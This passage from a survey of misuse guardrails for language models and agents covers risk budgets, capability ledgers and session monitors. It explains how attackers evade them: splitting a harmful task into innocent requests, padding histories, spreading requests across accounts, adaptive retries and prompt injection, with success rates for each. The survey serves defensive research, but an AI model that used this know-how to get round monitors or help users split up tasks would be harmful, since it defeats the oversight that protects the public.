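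Pan and colleagues tested the system against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker inserts instructions for the agent to follow. The following results are averages over four models.

| | No defence | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks in the user's prompt | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Success of attacks in material the agent reads | 48.6% | 29.7% |
| Tasks completed when there is no attack | 61.8% | 63.6% |

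Without the budget check, attacks in the prompt succeeded 85.5% of the time on average. This shows that the blocking matters, but not that a shared budget blocks better than a fixed cutoff at each step. A comparison with GuardAgent, a separate agent that checks actions, is more informative. On another benchmark with GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time under either defence, but the agent completed 76% of its tasks with the budget and 50% with GuardAgent. Part of this difference may come from features other than the budget, such as the chance to try another action. Smaller budgets blocked more attacks but also rejected more harmless steps.

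Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, start from past runs that someone has already labelled as failures or successes. Each step $j$ of a run gets a risk score $S_j$ between 0 and 1, and the score for the whole run is

$$S_{\text{run}} = 1 - \prod_j (1 - S_j)$$

The system accepts the run if this score is at most the cutoff $\lambda$. Otherwise it may abstain, search again or ask a human. This rule is equivalent to a budget, because $S_{\text{run}} \le \lambda$ exactly when the sum of the charges $-\ln(1 - S_j)$ is at most $-\ln(1 - \lambda)$.

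The method chooses $\lambda$ by *conformal risk control*, a statistical technique that does not require the scores to be calibrated. It counts the failures that each possible cutoff would have accepted among $n$ past runs, and picks the most permissive cutoff for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{accepted failures}}{n + 1} \le \text{target}$$

With 999 past runs and a target of 0.08, the cutoff may let through at most 79 failures. The probability that the next run is an accepted failure is then at most 0.08. This holds if the new run is *exchangeable* with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mixture of users, tasks and tools. The steps within a run may depend on one another in any way.

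In a simulation, searches became less reliable and tool outputs noisier partway through. After the change, a version of the method that scored only the final answer accepted failures in 10.4% of runs, above the 8% target, while the full method accepted them in 0.6%. Over the whole test, the full method intervened in 67.7% of runs, compared with 56.8% for the final-answer version. A simpler version that scored every step but did not adjust to the changes accepted failures in 1.3% of runs, so most of the gain came from scoring every step.

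The failures in these experiments were mostly unsupported answers and faulty tool outputs, for which an 8% target may be acceptable. Serious misuse would need a far lower target, which is hard to reach. Even with no failures, the left side of the formula is $1/(n+1)$, so a target of one in a million requires almost a million labelled runs. An attacker can also deliberately break the exchangeability assumption by changing tactics. Like the limit on a single session, the guarantee covers one run at a time, so at 8%, 10,000 runs could include 800 accepted failures.

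### The engineer and the splitter

The main objection to a budget is that it penalises heavy users. Suppose a security engineer makes 2,000 requests with a charge of 0.0001 each, for a total of 0.2, and a splitter makes four requests with a charge of 0.001 each, for a total of 0.004. A budget of 0.05 stops the engineer after 500 requests but lets the splitter complete twelve such tasks. A budget of 0.0039 stops the splitter at the fourth request but allows the engineer only 39. Any budget $B$ low enough to stop the splitter also stops the engineer, whose total is higher.

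One could argue that the budget gives the right result for the engineer. If each request adds an independent risk of 0.0001, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 2,000 leads to harm. This may fairly describe an agent that runs commands on a company's servers, where any command might delete something important. Budgets also suit the agent experiments and the racing car well, because their accidents are roughly independent.

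The risk of misuse depends largely on who is asking, so it is more like the earlier case of the person who either has the necessary equipment or doesn't. If the charge of 0.0001 means that 1 in 10,000 people who send such requests would do harm with any of the answers, the engineer's total risk is still 0.0001, and the budget has overcharged the engineer by a factor of 2,000. But the splitter's charges are too low.

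A budget again corrects both errors if it counts the risk each answer adds, given the requester's history. The engineer's later requests then use almost none of the budget, and the splitter's last piece far exceeds it. But this depends mostly on the risk estimate, which has to come from a monitor that can infer intent from many requests. A cutoff that took history into account would also refuse the last piece, so the budget's main added benefit is to limit separate small risks, which a cutoff allows to accumulate.

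Exempting very small charges from the budget, for example those below 0.0005, would work less well. The engineer could then work without interruption, but the splitter's total would still be only 0.004, and the exempt answers would bring back the *de minimis* problem.

A service could also give a larger budget to people who prove their identity and profession. The engineer's employer could probably arrange this easily, while many splitters could not. But if the charges are right, 1,000 engineers with a budget of 0.2 each may cause up to 200 harms on average. The larger budget therefore makes sense only if the service believes that verified users deserve lower charges, and in that case it should lower the charges directly.

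The most practical change would be to send requests to a human reviewer or a less capable model once the budget runs out, instead of refusing them. The engineer would lose time but could continue working. The change would not affect someone who splits up a harmful task without reaching the limit.

### Resets, exhaustion and the size of the budget

A budget that never resets eventually locks out every regular user, but resetting it often makes its guarantee weak. With a fresh budget of 0.05 each day, the union bound for a year is about 18, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Keeping the yearly bound at 0.05 would require a daily budget of about 0.00014, enough for one of the engineer's requests.

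Resetting the risk total each year is reasonable if the operator has decided to tolerate a certain amount of risk per year. However, a user who splits a harmful task into separate requests still has last year's answers. The service can reset the total and keep the request history, which it needs to count the right amount of risk for a piece requested after the reset. If it deletes both, the user can wait for the reset and then request the remaining pieces.

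Once the total reaches $B$, the guardrail refuses every answer that would add to it, however valuable the answer and however small the addition. An early run of trivial requests can therefore block an important one later. If users share a budget, one user can also use it up for everyone else, perhaps deliberately. Requiring more value per unit of risk as the budget shrinks would help, because the service would then refuse the least valuable requests first and keep some of the budget for later.

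Stopping may be dangerous for an agent's task. An agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assumes that abstaining is the cautious option for its guardrail, and states that cases in which abstaining carries risk need a separate analysis.

Someone must also decide how large $B$ should be, which no theorem can determine. The same paper describes $A_{\text{safe}}$ as a normative choice for the designer. A company that sets its own budget has a commercial reason to make it large, and the public, who would suffer much of the harm, has no say. The risks allowed under separate limits also add up, as they did for the town councils. If five services each accept a 1% chance of the same catastrophe in a year, the combined chance may be almost 5%.

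### Dividing a service-wide limit

Suppose a service receives a trillion requests a year and its operator accepts a 1% chance of a certain catastrophe in that time. An even split gives each request

$$\frac{0.01}{10^{12}} = 10^{-14}$$

Nobody could confirm by observation that the risk is this low. If each of $n$ independent trials has a probability $p$ of harm, the chance of seeing no harm is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true probability is no higher than $p$, one needs enough harmless trials to bring this chance down to 0.05, which gives

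$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For $p = 10^{-14}$ that is about $3 \times 10^{14}$ harmless trials, or 300 years of the service's traffic.

An even split is wasteful, as it was for the racing car, because questions about bread dough need no share of the risk. If only 1 request in 100,000 concerns the dangerous subject, the limit for each of those is $10^{-9}$, 100,000 times the limit under an even split. But these requests also arrive 100,000 times less often, so confirming the limit still takes 300 years. The number of requests doesn't affect this time, which is 3 divided by the yearly tolerance of 0.01.

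The operator therefore has to estimate the risk from parts that are easier to measure. If a catastrophe requires three failures in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is one in a billion. Testing each step would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The estimate depends on the list of steps being correct, and it leaves out any route to the catastrophe that nobody thought of.

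Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this kind of model to propose limits that could apply to all companies. They worry that companies which set their own incomparable thresholds will compete to make them weaker. For each route to harm, such as phishing or ransomware, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm from a success:

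$$E[\text{harm}] = N \times P_{\text{success}} \times h$$

They subtract the harm expected without AI, add up the results for all the routes, and multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 when anyone can buy access, less than 1 when the company screens its customers, and possibly more than 1 when people can download the model. Expected losses in dollars add up exactly, so this limit doesn't need the union bound.

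Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 with strong hacking abilities. They estimate that open access to such a model would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. They use $1 billion as a reference point, which is the damage threshold for a catastrophic incident under California's AI law SB 53. To stay below that threshold, the company would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under open access.

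The authors call these figures illustrative. The factors for release conditions are their own guesses, and the calculation starts from an estimate of global cybercrime, $500 billion a year, that could be too high by a factor of five or too low by a factor of two. The figures also leave out the benefits of AI for defenders. The $1 billion in the law refers to one incident, whereas the authors' total covers a whole year and consists mostly of small crimes. They are most confident that the harm from open access exceeds $1 billion across the full range of cybercrime estimates.

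A company could apply such a limit by deciding who gets access and under what checks, without counting individual requests. That avoids the $10^{-14}$ problem, but it requires evidence about attempts, success rates and safeguards. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons, where a very small probability of an enormous harm matters most.

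## Monitors that judge a whole session

A risk budget can stop the busy security engineer and let the splitter through, because it adds up scores without accounting for how the requests fit together. A monitor that reads the whole session can treat the requests as evidence of what the user is trying to do, or it can keep a record of what the user already has. For now, suppose that the splitter asks for A, B, C and D in one session and that the service can see the whole session.

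### Accumulating evidence

If the requests are independent within each group of users, each one multiplies the odds that the user is a splitter:

$$\frac{P(\text{splitter} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)} = \frac{P(\text{splitter})}{P(\text{ordinary})} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{splitter})}{P(x_i \mid \text{ordinary})}$$

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 100,000 and splitters are ten times as likely as ordinary users to ask for each piece.

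| Pieces requested | Odds that the user is a splitter | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 100,000 | 0.00001 |
| A | 1 to 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| A, B | 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 |
| A, B, C | 1 to 100 | 0.01 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 to 10 | 0.09 |

A guardrail that blocks at a probability of 0.05 would allow the first three pieces and block D. It would also block about ten ordinary users for every user it stopped from splitting up a harmful task.

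Unlike a risk budget, this method doesn't penalise people for sending many requests. If splitters and ordinary users send a request equally often, it doesn't change the odds, so the engineer can send 2,000 such requests without raising the odds. If splitters send a request half as often as ordinary users, it halves the odds, whereas the total in a risk budget never goes down.

However, the independence assumption often fails. If a university course covers all four pieces, a student who has asked for A and B is about as likely as a splitter to ask for C and D, so the last two requests provide almost no evidence of splitting. The correct odds after four pieces are then closer to 1 to 1,000, and a monitor that multiplied by ten each time would overstate them a hundredfold. It would make a similar mistake if a user asked for A four times because the first answers were unclear.

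No service has good data on how often users who split up harmful tasks send particular requests, so a language model has to judge the strength of the evidence. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that does this before it answers each message. The model looks for signs of manipulation across the conversation, scores two hypotheses about the user, and chooses its response accordingly.

### Capability ledgers

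A *capability ledger* records which pieces the user has received. Sun and colleagues write $\mathrm{Cap}(x)$ for the pieces that an ideal answer to request $x$ would supply. If $G$ is the set of pieces the user already has and $I$ is the set the task requires, the guardrail blocks $x$ when

$$I \subseteq G \cup \mathrm{Cap}(x)$$

A user who has A, B and C can still ask about anything except D. The guardrail refuses D however often the user asks for it, and unrelated requests can't remove A from the record. The guardrail also doesn't have to estimate a probability.

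The task must be specified in the ledger in advance, including every way of completing it. If E can replace D, the ledger needs a second set containing A, B, C and E. A ledger also doesn't catch a splitter who gets three pieces from the service and the fourth from a library, although the first three requests may be strong evidence of what that person is doing. Because $\mathrm{Cap}(x)$ describes an ideal answer, the ledger records a piece as supplied even when the model's actual answer was too vague to be useful.

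*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) keeps a similar record for AI agents, covering the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Reading the same confidential file a second time doesn't change this record, though it would increase a running sum of risk.

Fixed rules sort the 60 possible records into five levels, from "safe" to "violated". The researchers used 285 agent runs to estimate how often an agent moves from one level to another in a single step. If $P$ is the matrix of these probabilities, the chance that an agent at level $i$ commits a violation within $h$ steps is

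$$[P^h]_{i,\,\text{violated}}$$

They calculated this separately for four kinds of task. In communication tasks, such as writing to clients, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every level. The monitor intervenes when the probability exceeds a threshold.

On 72 further runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation (94.7%) and 4 of the 34 safe ones (11.8%). On average, it raised the alarm 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each step separately flagged 53% of the violating runs and 38% of the safe ones. When it could also see the last three steps, these figures rose to 58% and 47%, so the extra history mostly made it flag more runs of both kinds.

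Much of the monitor's accuracy may come from knowing the kind of task. Across all 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without looking at any steps, would do about as well as the monitor, catching 97% of the violations and wrongly flagging 12% of the safe runs.

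The labels are another weakness. Fixed rules assigned 85% of them, and the monitor relies on the same kind of rules. These rules detect that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the email contained any of that data, so some of the "violations" may have been harmless.

### Finding the answer that completes the task

A ledger with a fixed list of tasks can't cover everything people might attempt. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to recognise, without such a list, the answer that would complete a harmful task. It defines the closing turn $t^*$ as the first turn at which the conversation, including the answer the model is about to give, contains enough information for a capable person to carry out the task. The monitor should block that answer but none of the earlier ones.

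To get training data, the researchers used a program to search for sequences of innocent-looking questions that together would extract harmful information from a commercial model. An automatic evaluator marked the closing turn in each sequence. They collected 8,000 such conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, and another 8,000 harmless ones that used similar technical terms. Their monitor, TurnGate, is a small language model with 4 billion parameters. Training rewarded it for blocking at the closing turn and penalized it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

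They compared it with other monitors, including a *sequential monitor* of the kind Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025. This is an inexpensive language model instructed to reassess all of a user's requests together whenever a new one arrives. Its input doesn't include the answers. The figures below are for conversations that were not in TurnGate's training data.

| Monitor | Blocked at closing turn | Blocked earlier | Missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
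|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41% | 41% | 18% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 reading requests and answers | 14% | 7% | 79% | 17% |
| Sequential monitor using GPT-5.2 | 29% | 30% | 41% | 35% |
| Sequential monitor using a 4-billion-parameter model | 8% | 9% | 83% | 10% |
| Llama Guard, a standard guard model | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

TurnGate and GPT-5.2, in the first two rows, had the same rate of false blocks, but TurnGate stopped 82% of the harmful conversations in time, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. Both monitors could read the answers, so TurnGate's advantage came from its training. That training transferred only partly to new subjects. After training only on chemistry, TurnGate missed 50% of the harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 21% after training on cybersecurity.

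Sequential monitors look much better on the tasks Chen and colleagues collected. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested the original instructions on transcripts based on those tasks. One version flagged 94% of the harmful transcripts and at most 10% of the harmless ones. The difference probably comes from the attacks. Chen and colleagues split their tasks in advance, whereas Shen and colleagues used a program that adapted each question to the previous answers and kept the conversations that succeeded.

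### Flags that come too early

A monitor can flag a harmful session before anything harmful has happened, and researchers disagree about whether that counts as success. Suppose the monitor flags the fourth request, the agent takes its first harmful step at the sixth, and the task becomes possible with the eighth. Chen and colleagues would give the monitor full credit because the flag came in time, while Pramod and colleagues would give it none. Shen and colleagues would give it half in their main score, which divides the turn at which the monitor blocks the session by the turn at which the task becomes possible, here four by eight.

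Their benchmark defines a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. In one transcript, the window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a monitor whose first flag comes at message 1 or message 71 gets no credit. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including 582 split-up tasks of three to thirteen requests each. A language model wrote the agent's messages and the results of its tools.

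The following results are for one monitoring model with different instructions, at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor reads and rates | Split tasks flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| The whole transcript, rating the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| The whole transcript, rating the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
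| Suspicious passages that a first model has extracted | 93% | 50% |
| The requests and tool results, with one of Chen and colleagues' prompts | 94% | 14% |

Almost all the difference between the two columns comes from early flags. The figures in the second column are also somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. Fixing the threshold beforehand lowered the figures by about 12 percentage points on average.

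An early block gets no credit even though it prevents the harm. One possible justification is that the fourth request may look the same in an ordinary session, so a monitor that blocks there would block ordinary users too. But the harmless transcripts already measure how often that happens. If they are realistic and the monitor stays within the 10% limit on them, flagging a harmful session early does little harm when the purpose is to stop misuse. The penalty makes more sense when each flag goes to a human reviewer, who may open the transcript and find nothing wrong yet. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that most concerned preparatory steps, while one came before any harmful content.

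*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks spread over several messages, recommends that evaluations report how much of the history a monitor sees and the earliest point at which the harmful aim can be identified. These details would help distinguish a monitor that detects the harmful task quickly from one that flags everyone.

The benchmark also includes copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses. With most of the models tested, monitors that rated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies in which it refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. They would also be errors under a capability ledger, since a refusal supplies no piece. But a refused request may be as informative about the user as an answered one, and a safety team might well want to see it.

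### Long and padded histories

Someone who knows that a monitor reads the whole session can add harmless requests between the pieces. In theory this shouldn't affect a monitor that accumulates evidence, as long as attackers and ordinary users send the extra requests equally often. But if each extra request is slightly more typical of ordinary users and multiplies the odds by 0.9, then 22 of them cancel the evidence from one piece. A monitor that averages scores is more vulnerable. If four pieces score 0.5 each and 96 other requests score zero, the average is only 0.02. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis showing that averaging the scores for each turn can't be sufficient.

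Brown and colleagues tested padding on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. Their simplest monitor read only the latest requests, fewer than 100. It worked well when half of the requests were harmful, but with enough harmless ones, the earlier pieces of the task fell outside the range it read. They then kept a buffer of each user's most suspicious requests, up to 30 and of any age, and had a language model judge them together.

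Brown and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. With the buffer, the AUC of Llama-3-70B, a large general model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while a smaller guard model trained on such attacks improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. They report no single false-block rate, since the share of alarms that are correct depends on the amount of padding. Heavy padding still caused many more false positives for every classifier they tried.

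The buffer has a more basic weakness. It selects requests by their individual scores, so a piece that looks ordinary may never enter it. Before its special training, the guard model had an AUC of only 0.60 on individual split-up requests.

Reading the whole session avoids this problem but takes a lot of computation. A monitor that rereads a session of 200 messages after each new message reads 20,100 messages in total, about 100 times as many as one that reads each message once. Operators can reduce the computation by storing the intermediate results of earlier reading or by using summaries. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues use summaries to monitor agents that operate computers in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*.

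However, a summary may leave out the pieces of a split-up task because they look unremarkable. When Shen and colleagues gave Llama Guard a summary of each conversation, it missed 99.0% of the harmful conversations, compared with 99.8% without the summary. A summariser designed to look for such pieces might do better.

Showing a monitor more history doesn't always help, even when cost is no concern. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were only shown more of the history missed the task, but one that tracked the build-up of suspicious changes detected it.

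Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, compress the history differently. Before each action, a trained component turns the session so far into a compact internal signal that steers the agent away from harmful actions. Attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time, compared with about 20% to 34% under the strongest competing defence. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which the company running the model has but an outside monitoring firm usually doesn't.

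### Benign work that resembles a split task

The newspaper's proofreader and the reader trying to win the prize both need the answers to all four marked crossword clues. A capability ledger would block the fourth answer for both of them. A monitor that accumulates evidence might detect that the proofreader also asks about fonts and page layout, but a dishonest reader could ask about those too. If the two send the same requests throughout the session, the monitor has to treat them alike. It then has the same problem as a classifier of single requests, except that far fewer people ask for all four answers than for any one of them.

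The number of false blocks therefore depends on how common such benign work is. TurnGate blocked 17% of the harmless conversations in its test, but those conversations resembled the harmful ones far more closely than ordinary traffic does. Suppose 1 session in 100,000 is a split task and 1 in 1,000 is benign work that resembles a split task as closely as the test conversations did. At the rates from its test, TurnGate would block about 20 harmless sessions for every split task it stopped, even if it never blocked ordinary traffic.

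A ratio of twenty to one may be acceptable for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but probably not for a prize crossword. An operator can reduce the harm of each mistake by answering in general terms instead of refusing. Shen and colleagues suggest developing monitors that redirect a harmful conversation while keeping the model useful. With an agent, the service can also pause the work until a person approves the next step. The proofreader would then lose only a few minutes, but a splitter with a good cover story might also get approval.

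### Blocking and later detection

Only a monitor that acts before the service releases an answer can keep the last piece from the user. But it has to decide quickly, and an attacker learns something from every refusal about which requests fail. Shen and colleagues tested TurnGate against a program that changed its approach whenever TurnGate blocked it. The program succeeded in 26% of cases after one round of five attempts, and in nearly 68% after five rounds.

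Detection after an answer is released can use slower methods, take later requests into account, and leave the attacker unaware that anyone has noticed. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user. The service can't take back the answer, though, so later detection is most useful when the attacker still needs more help, or when the harm takes long enough to carry out that someone can intervene.

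A monitor can also combine the two. *THRD* (2026) describes one that evaluates each answer after the user has received it and uses the result when deciding how to handle the next turn. This works when harm builds up gradually, but it comes too late if that answer gave the user the last piece they needed.

For later detection, Anthropic uses Claude's self-assessments. Zhang and colleagues found that these flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Each assessment also records whether Claude refused and gives a one-sentence explanation. Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing power needed, according to 凤凰网, whereas a separate model that rereads everything can take almost a quarter of a system's computing power. Anthropic says its two-stage live check adds about 1%.

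The method works better with larger models. In a comparison of four model sizes reported by 凤凰网, the smallest caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate and the largest caught 96%. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, Claude still recognised most cases of the missing kind, including at least 80% of the fraud. This matters for split-up tasks because nobody can list them all in advance.

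O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method is circular, because persuasion that gets Claude to cooperate may also affect its judgement of the conversation. A small separate classifier reasons less well but isn't affected by the user's persuasion of Claude. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed, rule-based limits that Claude can't argue its way around. The 78% and 94% figures don't refute the objection, because they come from conversations in general, few of which involve a user who has deceived Claude.

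When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. That result fits O'Shei's objection, but 凤凰网 gives another explanation: attackers could see at once what triggered a block and try something else. An assessment made after the answer gives them no such feedback.

Since June 2026 the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. 凤凰网 reports that one customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and that Anthropic reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September the assessments also led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude to automate romance and investment scams. Both cases show that detection after the fact can find persistent misuse, but they don't show whether it would catch a handful of requests that each look innocent.

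## Whose requests are added together

A capability ledger, a risk budget and a session monitor each work from a list of requests, and someone has to decide which requests go on it. That was easy when the splitter sent all four pieces in one session. When the pieces come from several sessions or accounts, how requests are grouped largely determines whether the guardrail can stop the task.

If a service keeps a separate list of requests for each session or account, each list will be incomplete when one person uses several. *Magnet* (2026) compares sending the pieces of a task in successive turns of one conversation with sending each piece to a new agent. Splitting across sessions worked on some models and made little difference on others. Among failed attempts, refusals were most common when the requests were sent in one message, less common over several turns, and least common over several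 sessions. The researchers argue that services should monitor the entity behind the requests instead of the session. Even a single agent's work can end up on several lists. Pramod and colleagues point out that the pieces can go to different tools and outside agents, none of which has the broader context.

A single list for the whole service is too long because it combines different people's requests. In the crossword example, suppose three readers each ask about a different marked clue. A global capability ledger then contains three of the four answers, so the guardrail refuses the last clue to every reader from then on, although nobody has more than one answer. An intermediate unit, such as a network address, can both combine different people's requests and separate one person's. Thousands of students may share one university network address, while one of them also uses a phone on another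 network.

### Visible groups and hidden pooling

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways of grouping the same requests. A *visible group* contains the requests that the service can connect through accounts, timing, routing or other metadata. An *access coalition* is one person, or several working together, who can pool all the answers they receive. A coalition's requests may be spread across many visible groups, and one visible group, such as a shared office account, may contain requests from several coalitions. The harm depends on the coalitions, although the guardrail has information only about the visible groups.

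They show the consequence by comparing two cases in which four new accounts each ask about one of the marked clues. In the first, a single reader owns all four accounts and is about to win the prize dishonestly. In the second, the accounts belong to four strangers who will never meet. Every message, time and account detail is the same in both cases, so any guardrail based on those details makes the same decisions in both. Answering all four requests lets the dishonest reader win in the first case and does no harm in the second. Refusing one stops the dishonest reader in the first case but turns away an innocent reader in the second.

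A more capable guardrail has the same problem. Its risk scores, summaries and the model's draft answers all come from the same messages, so they are identical in both worlds. Sun and colleagues prove this for any signal the service derives from the requests. To tell the worlds apart, the service needs information from elsewhere, such as proof that two accounts have the same owner.

The argument means that the guardrail cannot be certain which accounts belong to the same reader, but it may still have evidence. Four accounts opened within the same hour and used only to ask about marked clues are more likely to belong to one reader than four accounts with years of questions about cooking. The model allows the guardrail to use such patterns, though they help less if ordinary users produce them too.

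A guardrail that had to be safe no matter which requests came from the same reader would refuse many people. If ten requests arrive for each of the four clues, there are 10,000 ways to choose one request per clue, and any of these combinations could come from a single reader. The guardrail can block every combination only by refusing all ten requests for one clue, a quarter of the traffic.

### The price of stopping a split task

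Sun and colleagues also calculate the best possible trade-off when the guardrail accepts some risk. For each piece of a task, the splitter sends one request and ordinary users send $c$ matched benign requests. The splitter gets one attempt per piece. The key assumption is *role exchangeability*, which means that each of the $c + 1$ requests is equally likely to be the splitter's, given everything the guardrail can observe.

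Let $d$ be the smallest $c$ among the pieces of a task, and let $D$ be the sum of $d$ over all the tasks the service wants to stop. $B$, which stood for the risk cap earlier, is now the average number of matched benign requests that the guardrail refuses. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the splitter gets every piece. For the least protected task, its lowest achievable value is

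$$\mathrm{ASR} = \max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}$$

Suppose 40, 10, 25 and 30 ordinary readers ask about the four marked clues, so $d = 10$. Another newspaper runs a similar competition, and 20 readers ask about its least popular marked clue, so $D = 10 + 20 = 30$. If the chatbot's operator accepts six false blocks on average, the lowest possible success rate is $1 - 6/30 = 0.8$. The guardrail achieves this by making one random choice for both competitions. With probability 0.2, it refuses every request for the least popular marked clue in each, which turns away 30 ordinary readers. Otherwise, it refuses nobody.

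The proof starts with a single piece. If the guardrail refuses the splitter's request for it with probability $p$, exchangeability means that the guardrail also refuses each ordinary request for that piece with probability $p$ on average, which causes $cp$ false blocks. The guardrail stops the task only if it refuses at least one piece, so to stop it with probability $r$, the refusal probabilities of the pieces must add up to at least $r$, by the union bound. Putting all of this probability on the least popular piece causes the fewest false blocks, $dr$. Stopping every task with probability $r$ therefore causes at least $Dr$ false blocks, so $r$ can't exceed $B/D$.

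The formula also shows that refusals can stop more split tasks when they are concentrated on one piece. The earlier random refusals, 10% of the requests for each of four pieces, stopped about 34% of split tasks. If the pieces are equally popular, refusing one piece completely with probability 0.4 stops 40% and turns away the same number of ordinary users on average.

Exchangeability fails when ordinary users are recognisable, and this helps the guardrail. Suppose the only honest requests for one marked clue in each competition come from a proofreading firm that uses the same account every week. The guardrail can refuse that clue to any account that hasn't asked for it before. The firm loses only its first answer, and the splitter's new account gets nothing.

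Sun and colleagues calculated both extremes for 91 tasks with 11,393 matched benign requests. If the benign requests for each piece come from one stable group, a rule like this stops every task while refusing about 0.8% of the benign requests, roughly one per task. If every ordinary user arrives through a new group, stopping every task means refusing 17.5% of the benign requests. For random groupings between these extremes, with refusals of benign requests limited to 1%, people who split up tasks had a median success rate of 80%, and the middle 90% of the results ranged from 36% to 91%.

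Repeated attempts remove the cases that favour the guardrail. When benign users are fully recognisable and false blocks are still limited to 1%, the success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. Honest users also try again after a refusal, so a guardrail that withstands sixteen attempts also refuses some honest users sixteen times. If the operator instead counts the people who never get an answer, extra attempts don't change the theoretical trade-off. But an adaptive splitter also learns from each decision what gets through, while the guardrail gets no feedback on whether its refusals were correct.

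### Testing the limits

Sun and colleagues started with 262 synthetic programming tasks that met the conditions for decomposition and kept the 91 in which each piece had at least ten matched benign requests. This left 365 pieces, which they call operations. They added 1.5 million ordinary requests, most of them from WildChat, to check how often a guardrail would refuse unrelated users.

For each piece, they treated one version of the request as the splitter's and the others as ordinary users', then rotated the splitter's role through all the versions, so the text gave no clue to who was pooling answers. To count as usable, a guardrail could refuse at most 1% of the matched benign requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. These results are for one attempt per piece.

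| Guardrail | Tasks completed by the splitter | Matched benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Best realistic monitor within both limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Perfect ledger for each visible group | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect ledger for all traffic | 0% | 22.3% |
| Guardrail that knows who pools answers | 0% | 0% |

The two ledgers are the most informative because the researchers gave both exact information about which piece each request would supply. With recognition perfect in both, the difference between stopping every task and stopping none came entirely from whose requests each ledger added together. The global ledger refused more people than necessary because it had to decide as requests arrived. On the same requests, a rule that knew the whole sequence in advance would have refused 17.1%.

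The 97.6% figure is for a monitor that reads a summary of related earlier requests along with the current one. It is weaker evidence about what monitors can do, because all the monitors based on general language models used a small model with 2 billion parameters and received only the first 400 characters of each request. The typical benign request was over 6,000 characters long and opened with background text, so in nearly every case the input was cut off before the actual question. The researchers had planned to test a larger model but dropped it because of the cost.

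A better monitor could recognise the pieces more reliably, but it couldn't beat the theoretical limit as long as the roles are exchangeable. The experiment makes them exchangeable by rotating them. Sun and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an attacker may word a request exactly as an ordinary user would. They acknowledge that the tasks are synthetic and the benign users constructed, and that public data don't show who pools answers or which accounts belong together. The experiments therefore show how the problem works but don't measure how often it occurs in real traffic.

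Requiring ten benign counterparts for every piece may also have excluded tasks that are easier to stop. On 11 further families of tasks, the monitor with the 97.6% result let through about 40% on the first attempt when each of the splitter's requests had only one benign counterpart. With nearly 12 counterparts, every method within the limits let through at least 99%. Monitoring therefore looks more promising for subjects that few people ask about, at least if the splitter can't keep trying.

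### Searching across accounts

Other researchers have had more success looking for related requests across all users' traffic. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request and its context into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests from all users. If no cluster is close enough, it starts a new one.

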